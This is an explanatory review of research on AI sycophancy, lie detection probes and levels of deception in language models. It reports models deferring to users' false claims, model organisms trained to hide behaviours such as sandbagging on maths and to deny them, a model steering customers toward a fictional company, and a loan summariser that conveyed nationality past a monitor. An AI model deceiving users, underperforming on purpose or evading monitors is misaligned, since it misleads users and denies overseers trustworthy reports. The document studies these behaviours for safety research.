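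Another result counts against revision, at least in models of this size. A model that revised its view sensibly would give more weight to an expert's opinion than to a beginner's. But the models agreed at almost the same rate with users who introduced themselves as beginners and those who introduced themselves as experts, with differences of at most 4.4% in any model.

### Heads that respond to false claims

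Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues for the second explanation, using twelve models from five companies whose weights anyone can download. The sycophancy prompts took the form "I believe the answer to this question is X. Am I correct?", with X right in half of them and wrong in the other half. For each attention head, Pandey measured how much its contribution to the network depended on whether the user was right:

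$$w = \left\lVert W\left(\bar{v}_{\text{wrong}} - \bar{v}_{\text{right}}\right)\right\rVert$$

Here $\bar{v}$ is the head's average output for each kind of prompt, and $W$ is the matrix through which the head adds that output to the shared activations. A head scores zero if its average output is the same whether the user is right or wrong.

Pandey then ranked the heads again on prompts that included no user opinion and asked whether a statement about some other question was true or false. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 were the same in both rankings, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the overlap between the top heads ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%.

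Pandey then set the output of the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero. The model's rate of agreement with wrong opinions rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging plain statements went from 69% to 70%. So the heads normally help this model correct the user. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference rather than knowledge, and that the models "register the error and agree anyway".

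The paper calls the true-or-false task "factual lying", although the model only reads false statements there and doesn't lie to anyone. Pandey explicitly uses "lying" in a mechanistic sense, for a signal that distinguishes true from false assertions, and makes no claim about intent or conscious knowledge. The "know" in the paper's title needs the same qualification.

These results are good evidence that the models can tell a mistaken user from a correct one. Meta's update of Llama-3.1-70B to Llama-3.3-70B, which changed only the post-training, is further evidence. Sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%, but the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. Apparently the model could already recognise errors, so the new training didn't need to teach it to.

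It is less clear that a model registers the error when it agrees with the user. Gemma-2-2B corrected the user 72% of the time, so an average over all the wrong opinions mostly reflects those cases. The heads might respond strongly in them and hardly at all in the other 28%. The model agrees more when the heads are silenced, which is what one would expect if it also agrees whenever their signal is weak.

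Qwen3-8B is more informative because it agreed with every wrong opinion in the test. A probe trained on that model to separate wrong from right user opinions also separated false from true statements, with an AUROC of 0.85. So the model contained information about what was true but agreed with the wrong opinions anyway. However, it was right about only 50% of the plain statements, no better than guessing, so it may have tended to answer yes to anything. Silencing its shared heads also reduced sycophancy by 61 percentage points, the opposite of the effect in Gemma.

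Pandey's comparison of layers doesn't settle whether the model noticed the mistake either. In two smaller models, the internal difference between trials where the model agreed and trials where it disagreed was largest before the final layer, then shrank. Pandey interprets this as the model detecting the mistake and then overriding that detection. But if the model reached the right answer in both kinds of trial and overrode it only when it agreed, the trials should look alike in the middle layers and separate at the end. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference kept growing until the last layer.

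*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) directly studies cases where a model gives in to the user, with a dataset that pairs questions where the model dropped its original answer for the user's with matched questions where it kept its answer. Pandey reports that probes for truth transferred poorly to such cases, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.62, and attributes this to the probes picking up features of their training task along with truth. That may be right, but transfer would also be poor if a model that gives in no longer represents the user's claim as false.

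### Agreement as a response to evidence

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, defend the third explanation. They suggest that sycophancy has less to do with pleasing the user than with a general and mostly useful tendency to revise answers when new information arrives. On this view, the model goes wrong by giving too much weight to the user's unsupported claims.

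Bayes' rule gives an idea of how much is too much. Suppose a model puts the odds at 20 to 1 for Canberra over Sydney, and someone who is right about such questions with probability $r$ names Sydney. The new odds for Canberra are

$$20 \times \frac{1-r}{r}$$

If $r$ is 0.9, the odds for Canberra fall to about 2.2 to 1, so the model should be less sure but still answer "Canberra". It should switch only if $r$ is above about 0.95. Shapira and colleagues use Bayes' rule as an ideal for judging updates, and don't claim that models follow it.

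Researchers tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) on questions that each model could answer correctly. They added a sentence to each question endorsing a plausible wrong option, and varied where the endorsement came from. The models followed an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool far more often than they followed the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user backed one wrong answer and a more credible source backed another, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

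The models still followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from another person without credentials. Wang and colleagues similarly found that, with the claimed expertise held fixed, "I believe" produced more agreement than "they believe", by 13.6% on average.

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the audience matters. In one condition, the prompt stated that the user would see the model's answer and could respond. In the other, only a private grader would see it. The user's false claim shifted the answers by about the same amount in both. To check that the models had processed who would see the reply, the researchers added a side task. One option earned 0.8 points if the user received the reply and nothing otherwise, while another always earned 0.4, so the better choice depended on the audience.

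This makes it unlikely that the models agreed because they calculated that it would please someone who was watching. The test doesn't rule out a trained habit of agreeing, though, because such a habit would persist even when the user couldn't see the answer. In both conditions, the model was also told that the user's approval would not affect its score, which may have removed its reason to please the user even when the user could see the answer.

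Another result in the same paper is hard to reconcile with the updating account. Shapira and colleagues gave two smaller models prompts in which the user hoped for a wrong answer, such as "I'd be pleased if you said" followed by the option. A user's hope is not evidence about a science question, yet Llama-3.1-8B gave in on 58% of questions, compared with 57% when users expressed beliefs or doubts, and Qwen2.5-7B gave in on 74%, compared with 51%. The comparison isn't exact, because each figure averages over different wordings, but a model that responded only to evidence should have ignored the hopes.

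The effect of users' emotions is weaker counterevidence. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compares models before and after they were trained to be warm. The warm models made 11 percentage points more errors than the originals when users stated false beliefs, and 12.1 points more when users also expressed emotions, so the emotions added only about 1 point to the gap.

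### The price of a stubborn model

If sycophancy is an excess of something useful, models that resist users might also resist good evidence. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models adopted an answer from the user or from a source that the prompt described as trustworthy. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the source's answer 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%.

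In half of these questions, the model had started with a wrong answer and the claim was correct, so the 21% and 78% don't measure sycophancy alone. Opus also rejected many corrections that would have helped it. Sonnet deferred more than Opus, but it also distinguished more between a user and a reliable source, by 20 points compared with Opus's 6.

Opus might be more confident in its first answers, which would make it harder to sway, whatever the source. To account for this, the researchers also compared each model's behavior before and after it was told to resist the user's opinions. The instructions mentioned only the user, but the models also adopted reliable sources' answers less often, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87 for the four commercial models).

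They then looked for a shared mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. From 512 examples of sycophancy, they estimated how much less likely the sycophantic answers would become if they set each weight to zero. To a first approximation, removing a weight $w$ changes the loss $\ell$ on an answer by

$$-w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

and a higher loss means a less likely answer. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set 1,000 of the remaining high scorers to zero, out of several billion. Sycophancy fell from 57% to 38% in Llama and from 51% to 29% in Qwen, and performance on most unrelated tasks stayed close to what it had been.

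Neither set of examples included a claim from a reliable source, but the models became less responsive to those too. Shapira and colleagues measured how far a claim moved the log-odds of the answer it named:

| Claim | Llama, before and after | Qwen, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| A user names a wrong answer when the model was right | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| A reliable source names the right answer when the model was wrong | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |

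A shift of 5.59 multiplies the odds of the named answer by about 270, and a shift of 3.63 multiplies them by about 38. In Llama, the pruning weakened useful corrections by more than half but harmful deference by only about a third. In Qwen, it weakened harmful deference more than useful corrections.

Finally, they repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. About a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as before. By comparison, 70% to 85% were the same when they reran the original selection on new examples of sycophancy, so the two behaviours rely on some of the same weights, but far from all of them.

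### What a shared part can show

This is another kind of same-mechanism argument. The original version compares true answers with false ones and concludes that the false ones aren't lies, while Shapira and colleagues compare deference to users with good updating and conclude that deference is a case of updating. They have much better evidence for a shared mechanism than the observation that every answer comes from the same loop, because they changed particular weights and found that both behaviours weakened.

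The shared weights still don't show that a deferring model has changed its mind. An employee who is persuaded by her boss and one who only pretends to be must both work out what the boss thinks and then repeat it, so an injury that stopped them taking in the boss's opinion would end both the persuasion and the pretence. The 1,000 weights might have a similar role, such as carrying a named answer from the prompt to the output, which a model needs to do whether it revises its view or merely complies.

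Pandey's argument has the same form but reaches the opposite conclusion. The model uses some of the same attention heads when it agrees with a mistaken user as when it evaluates false statements, and Pandey infers that it recognises the user's mistake. But a model that revises its estimate in response to the user also needs to compare the user's claim with that estimate before deciding how far to move, so heads that respond to the conflict would be useful whether the model updates its estimate or overrides it.

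So both sets of findings can be correct. A model might register that the user's claim conflicts with what it has learned, but give the claim too much weight and end up favouring it. That model has noticed a conflict, so it isn't agreeing blindly, but by the time it answers it no longer judges the claim to be mistaken. Its final estimate for the same answer can't favour both Canberra and Sydney.

The prompts may also matter. Pandey asked models to judge the user's claim ("Am I correct?"), which invites a comparison with the facts. Shapira and colleagues asked for an option letter, so the model could adopt the user's answer without judging it. When Pandey ranked heads by patching them one at a time, the two tasks shared only 3 of their top 15 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 10 and 11 in two other models. The evidence for a shared error signal is therefore weak in Llama-3.1-8B, which several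 other studies rely on.

### Following the opinion through the network

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) kept only questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when a user endorsed a wrong option. The model therefore gave in to the user in every case they studied, which avoids one of the gaps in Pandey's evidence.

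The researchers also needed to separate the effect of the user's opinion from the change in the answer, since the two occur together when a model gives in. Suppose the right answer is "(D) Helium" and the user believes "(B) Hydrogen". A model that gives in changes its output from D to B. In a control prompt with no opinion, the researchers swapped the two labels so that B became the right answer. The output again changes from D to B, but this time because the correct label has changed. Any part of the network that matters only in the first case probably has to do with the opinion.

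In Llama-3.1-8B, the user's opinion began to affect the final token position at around layer 12, before the model started retrieving an answer at layer 17. A small set of early heads carried the opinion. When Chen and colleagues replaced the output of four of these heads with their output from the plain run, sycophancy fell from 100% to 13.5%. Most of the same heads were involved when the user only described the wrong answer, for instance as the lightest element, which makes up most of a star, so the heads weren't just copying a word.

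The later heads that retrieve the answer were largely the same in the sycophantic run and the control. A probe could decode the right answer from their output when the question was asked plainly, and the user's wrong answer when the user had given an opinion first. Chen and colleagues conclude that the opinion redirects retrieval.

This is evidence against one sort of override, where the model retrieves "Canberra" and a later step replaces it with "Sydney". The user's suggestion seems instead to steer the search straight to "Sydney". The evidence doesn't fully support revision either, because a model that never retrieved the right answer had nothing to weigh the user's word against. These measurements would also miss a sign that the user is wrong if that sign lay in other heads or didn't name a particular answer. Chen and colleagues think Pandey's heads probably reflect truthfulness rather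 than opinion, because Pandey found them by contrasting right opinions with wrong ones.

The results differed when the user expressed doubt without suggesting an answer, as in "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Only 4 of the 10 most important early heads in Llama were the same as before. Several of the others strongly encoded the model's original, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues suggest that these heads suppress it.

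The probes show that the heads encode "D", but not that anything in the model still represents D as true. The model wrote that answer earlier in the conversation, and it has to identify the answer to abandon it. A person who sincerely withdraws a claim must also have in mind which claim she is withdrawing.

Chen and colleagues also compared Llama with its version from before post-training, which already had most of the important heads of both kinds. Post-training barely changed the average effect of the heads that retrieve answers, from 0.117 to 0.118, but more than doubled that of the opinion heads, from 0.051 to 0.116. So post-training seems to have increased the influence of stated opinions on the model, possibly because raters liked agreement, because following context was useful, or both.

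### When the model reasons first

Models that write out their reasoning give researchers more to examine than a single answer letter. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, studied four small reasoning models on school science questions they could usually answer. A wrong suggestion alone often failed to sway them, so the user talked about personal worries or experiences for several turns before suggesting a wrong answer.

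After each sentence of the model's reasoning, Duszenko measured which answer it would give if it had to stop there. One example asked about the edges of tectonic plates. The right answer was earthquakes and volcanoes, but the user, whose grandmother had lost her village to a tsunami, suggested tidal waves and sedimentation. The model initially favoured the right answer, with log-odds of +5.4 (about 220 to 1 in favour). After a sentence that mentioned the destroyed village, the log-odds fell to −2.4 (about 11 to 1 against).

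Duszenko calls a sentence like this a sycophantic anchor. To find these anchors, Duszenko generated 20 continuations from just before each sentence and 20 from just after it. A sentence counts as an anchor if it lowers the share of correct final answers by at least 50 percentage points, for example from 14 in 20 to 4 in 20.

In the tsunami case, the model still favoured the right answer for several sentences after reading the user's suggestion. This is better evidence than a single-letter answer that a model may have the truth available and then lose it. Probes suggest that this is common, and that the outcome wasn't fixed when the user finished writing. They could predict an anchor with a balanced accuracy of only 55% to 68% at the end of the prompt, but 73% to 78% by the anchor itself.

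Duszenko suggests that the model suppresses its knowledge of the right answer, but the study doesn't test this. After the anchor, the model favours the wrong answer even when it has to answer immediately, as one would expect if it had persuaded itself that answer was right. In a sample from one model, 41% of the anchors gave plausible but false reasons for the user's answer, which resembles self-persuasion. Another 22% treated the user's suggestion as a requirement to satisfy, which is closer to compliance.

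### An experiment that would decide

A better test would start with questions that a model answers correctly until the user endorses a wrong answer, as the test by Chen and colleagues does. It would also need control cases in which the model agrees with a user who is right. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a user who believes that 18 − 12 is 6.

The researchers would then take two measurements after the user has spoken. They would read the model's truth estimate as it answers, using a direction that they had already shown to affect its judgments. And they would set it a later task that depends on the fact without mentioning the dispute, such as filling in a destination for a flight to Australia's capital. The three explanations predict different results:

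| Explanation | Truth estimate as the model agrees | Destination in the later task |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't notice the error | The same whether the user is right or wrong | Probably Canberra |
| It registers the error and is overridden | Favours Canberra | Canberra |
| It revises its answer | Favours Sydney | Sydney |

The later task should be one the user won't see, because a model that tends to please users might otherwise book Sydney to stay consistent. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) makes a similar comparison in group discussions between models, recording each model's public position and private answer in every round. Earlier studies mostly found compliance, with models agreeing in public but giving a different answer in private. In this study, models often adopted a falsehood in their private answers but rarely endorsed it in public. Both patterns show that a model's output in a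 conversation can differ from its output elsewhere, so agreement alone is a poor guide to what the model would output outside the conversation.

The truth estimate would be harder to read. If a probe favoured Sydney after the user's claim, the model might have revised its view, or the probe might have picked up the user's opinion, as some earlier probes picked up Alice's. The researchers would first have to show that the probe still favours Canberra when the user insists on Sydney and the model corrects them.

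## Can measurements inside a model tell a lie from an honest mistake?

If a model's lies and honest mistakes were alike internally, no detector that read its activations could tell them apart. A detector that could would show that the same-mechanism argument is wrong about at least the lies it identified. But a detector can pass many lie-detection tests without being able to tell lies from honest mistakes.

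Suppose researchers prompt a model to answer truthfully in half the trials and to lie in the other half, then train a probe to tell the two halves apart. The lies differ from the true answers in truth and in the preceding instructions as well as in sincerity, so the probe could get a perfect score by detecting falsehood or the instruction to lie. Honest mistakes are a better control than true answers because they are false, like the lies, but sincere.

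The lies need checking too, because a false statement is a usable example only if the model believes the opposite, as Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Researchers often ask the model the same question in a neutral setting and assume that the belief carries over. That assumption can fail. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim, though it dropped most other characters as soon as a user told it to stop role-playing. They think the prompt had changed what Gemini believed about its identity. If so, "I am Qwen" was closer to an honest mistake than to a lie.

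### How a model lies on request

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, a small Llama model lies about Australia's capital. Its late layers strongly favour "Canberra" just before it starts to form lies, then switch to wrong cities, and the model answers "Melbourne".

The researchers switched off parts of the network across 200 prompts to find out which ones produce the lie. When they disabled MLPs in the early and middle layers, at the formatting tokens between the question and the reply, the model often told the truth despite being instructed to lie. The same change had much less effect when the model was instructed to tell the truth. Information about the subject ("Australia") reaches the formatting tokens at around layer 10, and information about the instruction to lie reaches them at around layers 11 and 12. The result then passes to the last position at around layer 13.

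The model's lying depended on very few of its attention heads. The researchers chose heads one at a time, each time adding the one whose removal reduced lying most. They used questions that the model rarely got wrong when it answered honestly, so it had the right answers available. Removing 12 of the model's 1,024 heads reduced its false answers to the level of its ordinary errors. In another example, the model described Jeff Bezos as a cook from New Orleans when the prompt asked for a made-up answer. With 20 heads removed, it correctly described him as the founder of Amazon.

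These heads may just carry the instruction to lie, so removing them could be like stopping a person from hearing the request. Even so, the lie depended on extra processing in a few parts of the network, and without it the model could still give the true answer.

The same paper found that the activations for honest errors were generally closer to those for true answers than the activations for lies were, as one would expect if honest mistakes come from the normal way of answering. But only the prompts for the lies included an instruction to lie, so some of the distance may reflect the prompts.

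Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, followed the representation of truth through the layers of the same Llama model. At each layer they found the direction that separates true statements from false ones, once with honest prompts ($\theta_h$) and once with prompts that told the model to lie ($\theta_l$). They compared the two directions by their cosine similarity:

$$\frac{\theta_h^\top \theta_l}{\lVert\theta_h\rVert\,\lVert\theta_l\rVert}$$

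The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The directions were nearly parallel at first, began to separate around layer 9 and were almost opposite by the later layers. The pattern held for many of the researchers' 156 wordings of the instruction to lie.

The late reversal is to be expected, because a model that lies about whether a statement is true has to output the opposite word. A similar reversal occurred when the model had to describe an object's position from another person's viewpoint, so it isn't specific to lying. The early agreement is more informative, because it suggests that the model first separates true from false in its usual way, even when it is about to lie.

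Yang and colleagues used hallucinations as a control. They compared questions that the model got wrong in at least eight of ten attempts with questions it got right at least that often. For the questions it got wrong, its activations separated true from false less clearly, and there was no stable direction to reverse. This fits the idea that an honest mistake starts from a bad estimate rather than overriding a good one, as a lie does.

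The control is imperfect because the hallucinations came from different questions and without any instruction to lie. A harder test would tell the model to lie about the questions it usually gets wrong. If it followed that instruction, it would often tell the truth by accident, as Sartre's prisoner did.

### What a lie detector may really detect

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how easily a probe can confuse lies with instructions to lie. Suppose half the trials tell the model to be honest and half tell it to deceive, and let $d_{\text{honest}}$ and $d_{\text{deceptive}}$ be the rates at which it lies in each half. The labels "the instruction was deceptive" and "the model lied" then agree in this share of trials:

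$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-d_{\text{honest}})+d_{\text{deceptive}}\right]$$

If the model lies 5% of the time under honest instructions and 95% of the time under deceptive ones, its behavior matches the instruction in 95% of trials. A probe that detected only the instruction would therefore look like an excellent lie detector. In one control experiment, the researchers inserted replies that stated no answer, so none could be a lie, and the probes still distinguished honest instructions from deceptive ones.

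After finding that many probes failed on role-playing models, von Klinski and colleagues looked for other shortcuts that probes might take. In one test, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 and told the model to put its answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke this rule, while a wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. A probe that had learned to detect disobedience would flag the correct answer as the lie. A second test made the false answer more probable than the true one, and a third gave the model a character who privately believed something false. Each of eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three tests, but a new probe, trained partly on answers that conflicted with instructions, passed them all.

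### Models trained to keep a secret

Cooney, Africa and Irving, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested four detectors on two kinds of lies. For the first kind, they prompted 31 models, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie about trivia questions that the models answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They used 64 prompts that encouraged lying and 64 that encouraged honesty. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged.

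For the second kind, they built 13 model organisms, which are models trained to show a behaviour so that researchers can study it. These had seven hidden behaviours between them, such as inventing citations about AI safety or deliberately doing badly on maths questions in English. Each organism denied its behaviour when asked.

One of them treated every user as a woman. When a user asked it to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, it used the feminine form, "contente". When a user asked directly whether it believed they were male or female, it wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female and should deny knowing, then replied that it had no information about the user's gender.

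A model can learn to say something false without believing that it is false. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of earlier model organisms and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. For their own organisms, they kept only answers with clear signs of the belief in the written reasoning. They also tested some of the beliefs in new situations. The gender organisms acted on their beliefs in 60% of cases for one base model and 78% for the other, and the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions.

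Three of the detectors don't read the model's written reasoning. Their median scores fell sharply from the requested lies to the trained ones:

| Detector | What it reads | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations, averaged over the reply | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
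| Unrelated questions | The model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

On requested lies, all the detectors tended to work better on more capable models. On trained lies, two of the three had a balanced accuracy barely above chance. This drop is partly due to the threshold, which the researchers set so that each detector would flag 1% of ordinary replies. The Apollo probe was nearly useless at that threshold, but it still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, with an AUROC of 0.75.

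Training seems to explain most of the drop in the Did-You-Lie probe's accuracy. When Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary model the gender secret in a prompt, this probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85. The other two probes did poorly on the prompted secret too, so they seem to detect this kind of lie poorly whether a model is trained or prompted to tell it.

The fourth detector was another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the whole conversation, including the written reasoning, and judged whether the model had lied. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. This score is partly a result of how the researchers chose the examples. They kept only those in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which is the same evidence the judge was looking for.

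None of this compares lies with honest mistakes, because the honest controls were true denials, such as the gender organism's reply that it didn't know the user's age or hair colour.

### Two earlier results

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, a 2025 paper by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, introduced the Apollo probe and reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The probe scores a reply by averaging its tokens' scores, but the code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, pooled across all ordinary replies. With the threshold corrected, detection on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The error doesn't affect the probe's AUROC.

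Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues also published in 2025, collects many types of lies, some requested and some trained. They found that existing detectors were close to chance in many settings. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, looked into the reasons using four of its tests. They trained simple probes on other examples of deception, then compared them with fresh probes trained on half of each test and scored on the other half. These are the AUROC scores for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at the deeper of two layers:

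| What the model lies about | Probe trained elsewhere | Probe trained on the same test |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, such as whether it is human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a question on a hazardous subject | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.13 means the probe usually gave the honest reply a higher deception score than the lie. It had picked up a real difference between them but scored it in the wrong direction. The fresh probes show that lies and honest replies differed inside the model in all four tests. However, a probe trained and tested on the same collection can use any quirk that separates the two groups, so its score doesn't measure how well anyone can detect lying.

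Some of the labels are doubtful too, because some of the supposed lies may have been correct answers. Cooney and colleagues had a model recheck the questions on hazardous subjects, using examples from Llama 3.3 70B. The checking model disagreed with the official answer for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest replies.

### Catching a lie to test a lie detector

To include a lie in a test of lie detectors, researchers must show that the model believes the opposite of what it says. This is already a form of lie detection, so the test can contain only lies that some method has caught. If some lies escape every current method, researchers can't use them to measure how often detectors fail.

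The reasoning is less circular when the evidence of belief comes from a source other than the detector. The French translation is evidence about what the gender organism believes, and researchers can then probe its activations while it denies having that belief. But the translation comes from another conversation, so they still have to assume that the belief was present during the denial.

Asking the model isn't reliable either. Cooney and colleagues asked an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B about four of the hidden behaviours. It hadn't been trained to have any of them, but it falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions. *Telling FIBS* also points out that models can do more and more without writing out their reasoning. This makes written reasoning weaker evidence of what they believe.

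*Telling FIBS* tested newer probes on seven of Cooney and colleagues' organisms and one new one. It trained them mostly on conversations whose text shows that a statement is false, such as a reply that contradicts an earlier search result. The most flexible probe, which reads many layers and tokens at once, had an AUROC of at least 0.90 on five of the eight organisms, and 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with gender secrets. So the earlier detectors had missed information that was in the activations. But comparing the model's own probabilities of admitting and denying a lie worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.91, so reading the activations added little here. The test also kept only lies that a judge could recognise from the written reasoning.

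The probe scored an AUROC of only 0.63 on the maths organism. *Telling FIBS* argues that the probe may have been right, because the model might not believe, when asked, that it underperforms. The AUROC rose to 0.93 after the researchers added an example of the hidden behaviour to the conversation. Their explanation is reasonable, but it shows how hard it is to test a probe without an independent way to know what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues counted such denials as lies because of the model's written reasoning, while *Telling FIBS* questioned that label after a probe failed to flag them.

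The closest comparison between a lie and an honest mistake comes from their own model organism. They trained it to steer business customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company, and to behave normally with users on a free plan. When asked whether it had this goal, it gave both groups the same denial. The probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers and 2% of those to free users.

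The weights are the same in both cases, and the denial is arguably false in both, since the model has the goal in other conversations. The researchers suggest that the model "believes" the denial when talking to free users. If so, the probe distinguished a lie from something like an honest mistake. But they have no independent evidence that the denial to free users is sincere, and the instructions that identify the type of customer also differ.

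### Why a failed detector doesn't rescue the argument

According to the same-mechanism argument, no false statement from a language model is a case of knowing better. Requested lies are good counterexamples. The model can give the right answer, its activations favour that answer before the lie takes over, and removing a few heads brings the answer back. (Whether a requested lie is meant to mislead anyone is another matter, since the person who asked for it may know that it is false.)

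A defender of the argument could limit it to errors that nobody asked for. Yang and colleagues' experiment supports this, because the hallucinations lacked the pattern found in requested lies. But this defence relies on an internal difference between lies and mistakes, and the original argument was meant to rule out lying without checking for such a difference.

The poor results on trained lies would support the argument only if the detectors failed because those lies were the same inside the model as honest answers. The detectors could also have failed because the model wasn't lying, the threshold was wrong, or the probe had learned to detect something else. Newer probes did better on mostly the same models, which makes it less likely that the lies and honest answers had no internal difference to detect.

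If no general lie detector ever works, the reason may be that different lies have no internal pattern in common. Smith and colleagues expect this for simple forms of deception, such as a trained response to a trigger. They compare lie detection with interrogation, which works to some extent because people are often stressed when they lie. An interrogator who relies on stress will miss a calm liar, so failing to detect a lie doesn't show that the speaker was honest.

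## When does a false answer show an intention to mislead?

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, give three possible explanations. The model may lack good information and produce a plausible sentence. It may have evidence against the claim but agree with the user because its training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief would serve. The sentence is the same in all three cases, but only in the third would the model be choosing the falsehood for its effect on the user.

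The toy formula has no term for the hearer, so it can represent such a choice only if the pressure depends on who is listening:

$$P(\text{Sydney}) = \sigma(p_h - t)$$

Here $t$ is the truth estimate, as before, and $p_h$ is the pressure towards "Sydney" given what the hearer already knows. If $t$ is 3 and $p_h$ is 5 for a hearer who doesn't know the capital, the probability of "Sydney" is 0.88. If $p_h$ is 0 for a hearer who does know it, the probability is 0.05. A good test for an intention to mislead therefore changes what the hearer knows while keeping the facts the same.

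### From the stick insect to the poker bluff

People who study animals face the same difficulty, and Smith and colleagues adapt a scheme of levels of deception that R. W. Mitchell and N. S. Thompson introduced in 1986. The lowest level is passive deception. For example, a stick insect's body fools predators, but the insect does nothing to cause this and can't stop it.

Conditioned deception is a reflex or learned habit triggered by a situation. For example, a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden once it is let out. Its owner formed a false belief, but the dog may have learned only that whining gets the door opened.

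Tactical deception is an act that someone performs because of its effect on another's mind. A poker player bluffs because she expects her opponent to believe she has a strong hand and to fold. If she thought he had seen her cards, she would play differently.

Smith and colleagues suggest testing whether the dog is using a tactic by watching what it does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it whines just as much, it is probably acting from habit. If it whines less, that is weaker evidence of a tactic than it seems, because a dog can also learn that whining never works on a frowning owner. The evidence for a tactic is stronger if the dog adjusts to signs of disbelief it has never encountered.

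Most of the false answers that researchers have studied in language models fit the lower levels. A made-up birthday is rather like the stick insect's appearance, because training has shaped the model to produce text that looks like an answer, whoever is asking. A model that researchers train to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice has a conditioned response. Sycophancy doesn't look tactical either, at least in the test by Shapira and colleagues, where it changed little when the user would not see the reply.

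In other cases, it is harder to tell whether a model intended to mislead. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which then made the decision. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants of disfavoured nationalities in more critical language, which conveyed the information without the monitor detecting it. The model might have planned this, or it might have just picked up a habit of harsher description. They would guess it was a habit, because the training task was so narrow, but they think only further investigation could settle the question.

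### Acting a part

Researchers can mistake a reflex for a strategy, but they can also mislabel a falsehood as deception when the model is playing a role or when the prompt has changed what it believes. Smith and colleagues give an example of role-play from the MASK honesty benchmark, in which a prompt casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security incident from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all the documents were safe, but it also described its own upright posture and calm expression, as if it were writing a story. It may therefore have been like an actor speaking false lines on stage, who doesn't intend the audience to believe them.

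Smith and colleagues also asked several Google models whether they would expect such prompts in real use. Most found most of MASK's prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications, and Gemini often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. But the question itself may have prompted this suspicion, so the answers don't show whether the model had it while reassuring the President.

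A model can also treat a scenario as an instruction. In one test, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the correct answer will help build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 gave a wrong letter, then said it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. Someone trying to deceive the user wouldn't announce it. Smith and colleagues think the model was probably trying to refuse while obeying the demand for one letter, though it may have meant to deceive and been unable to leave out the explanation.

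The best example of a changed belief is Gemini's persistent claim to be Qwen. When the prompt told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it did not hold on to the claim in the same way. So the same false sentence may be sincere under one prompt and a performance under another.

### Role-play all the way down

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, explain chatbot behavior in general as role-play. A chatbot continues a text that describes a character, usually a helpful assistant, and plays whatever part the text suggests. On their view, there is no true voice behind the parts, so it makes little sense to speak literally of the chatbot's beliefs or intentions. Taken literally, it can only make things up, not lie or make an honest mistake.

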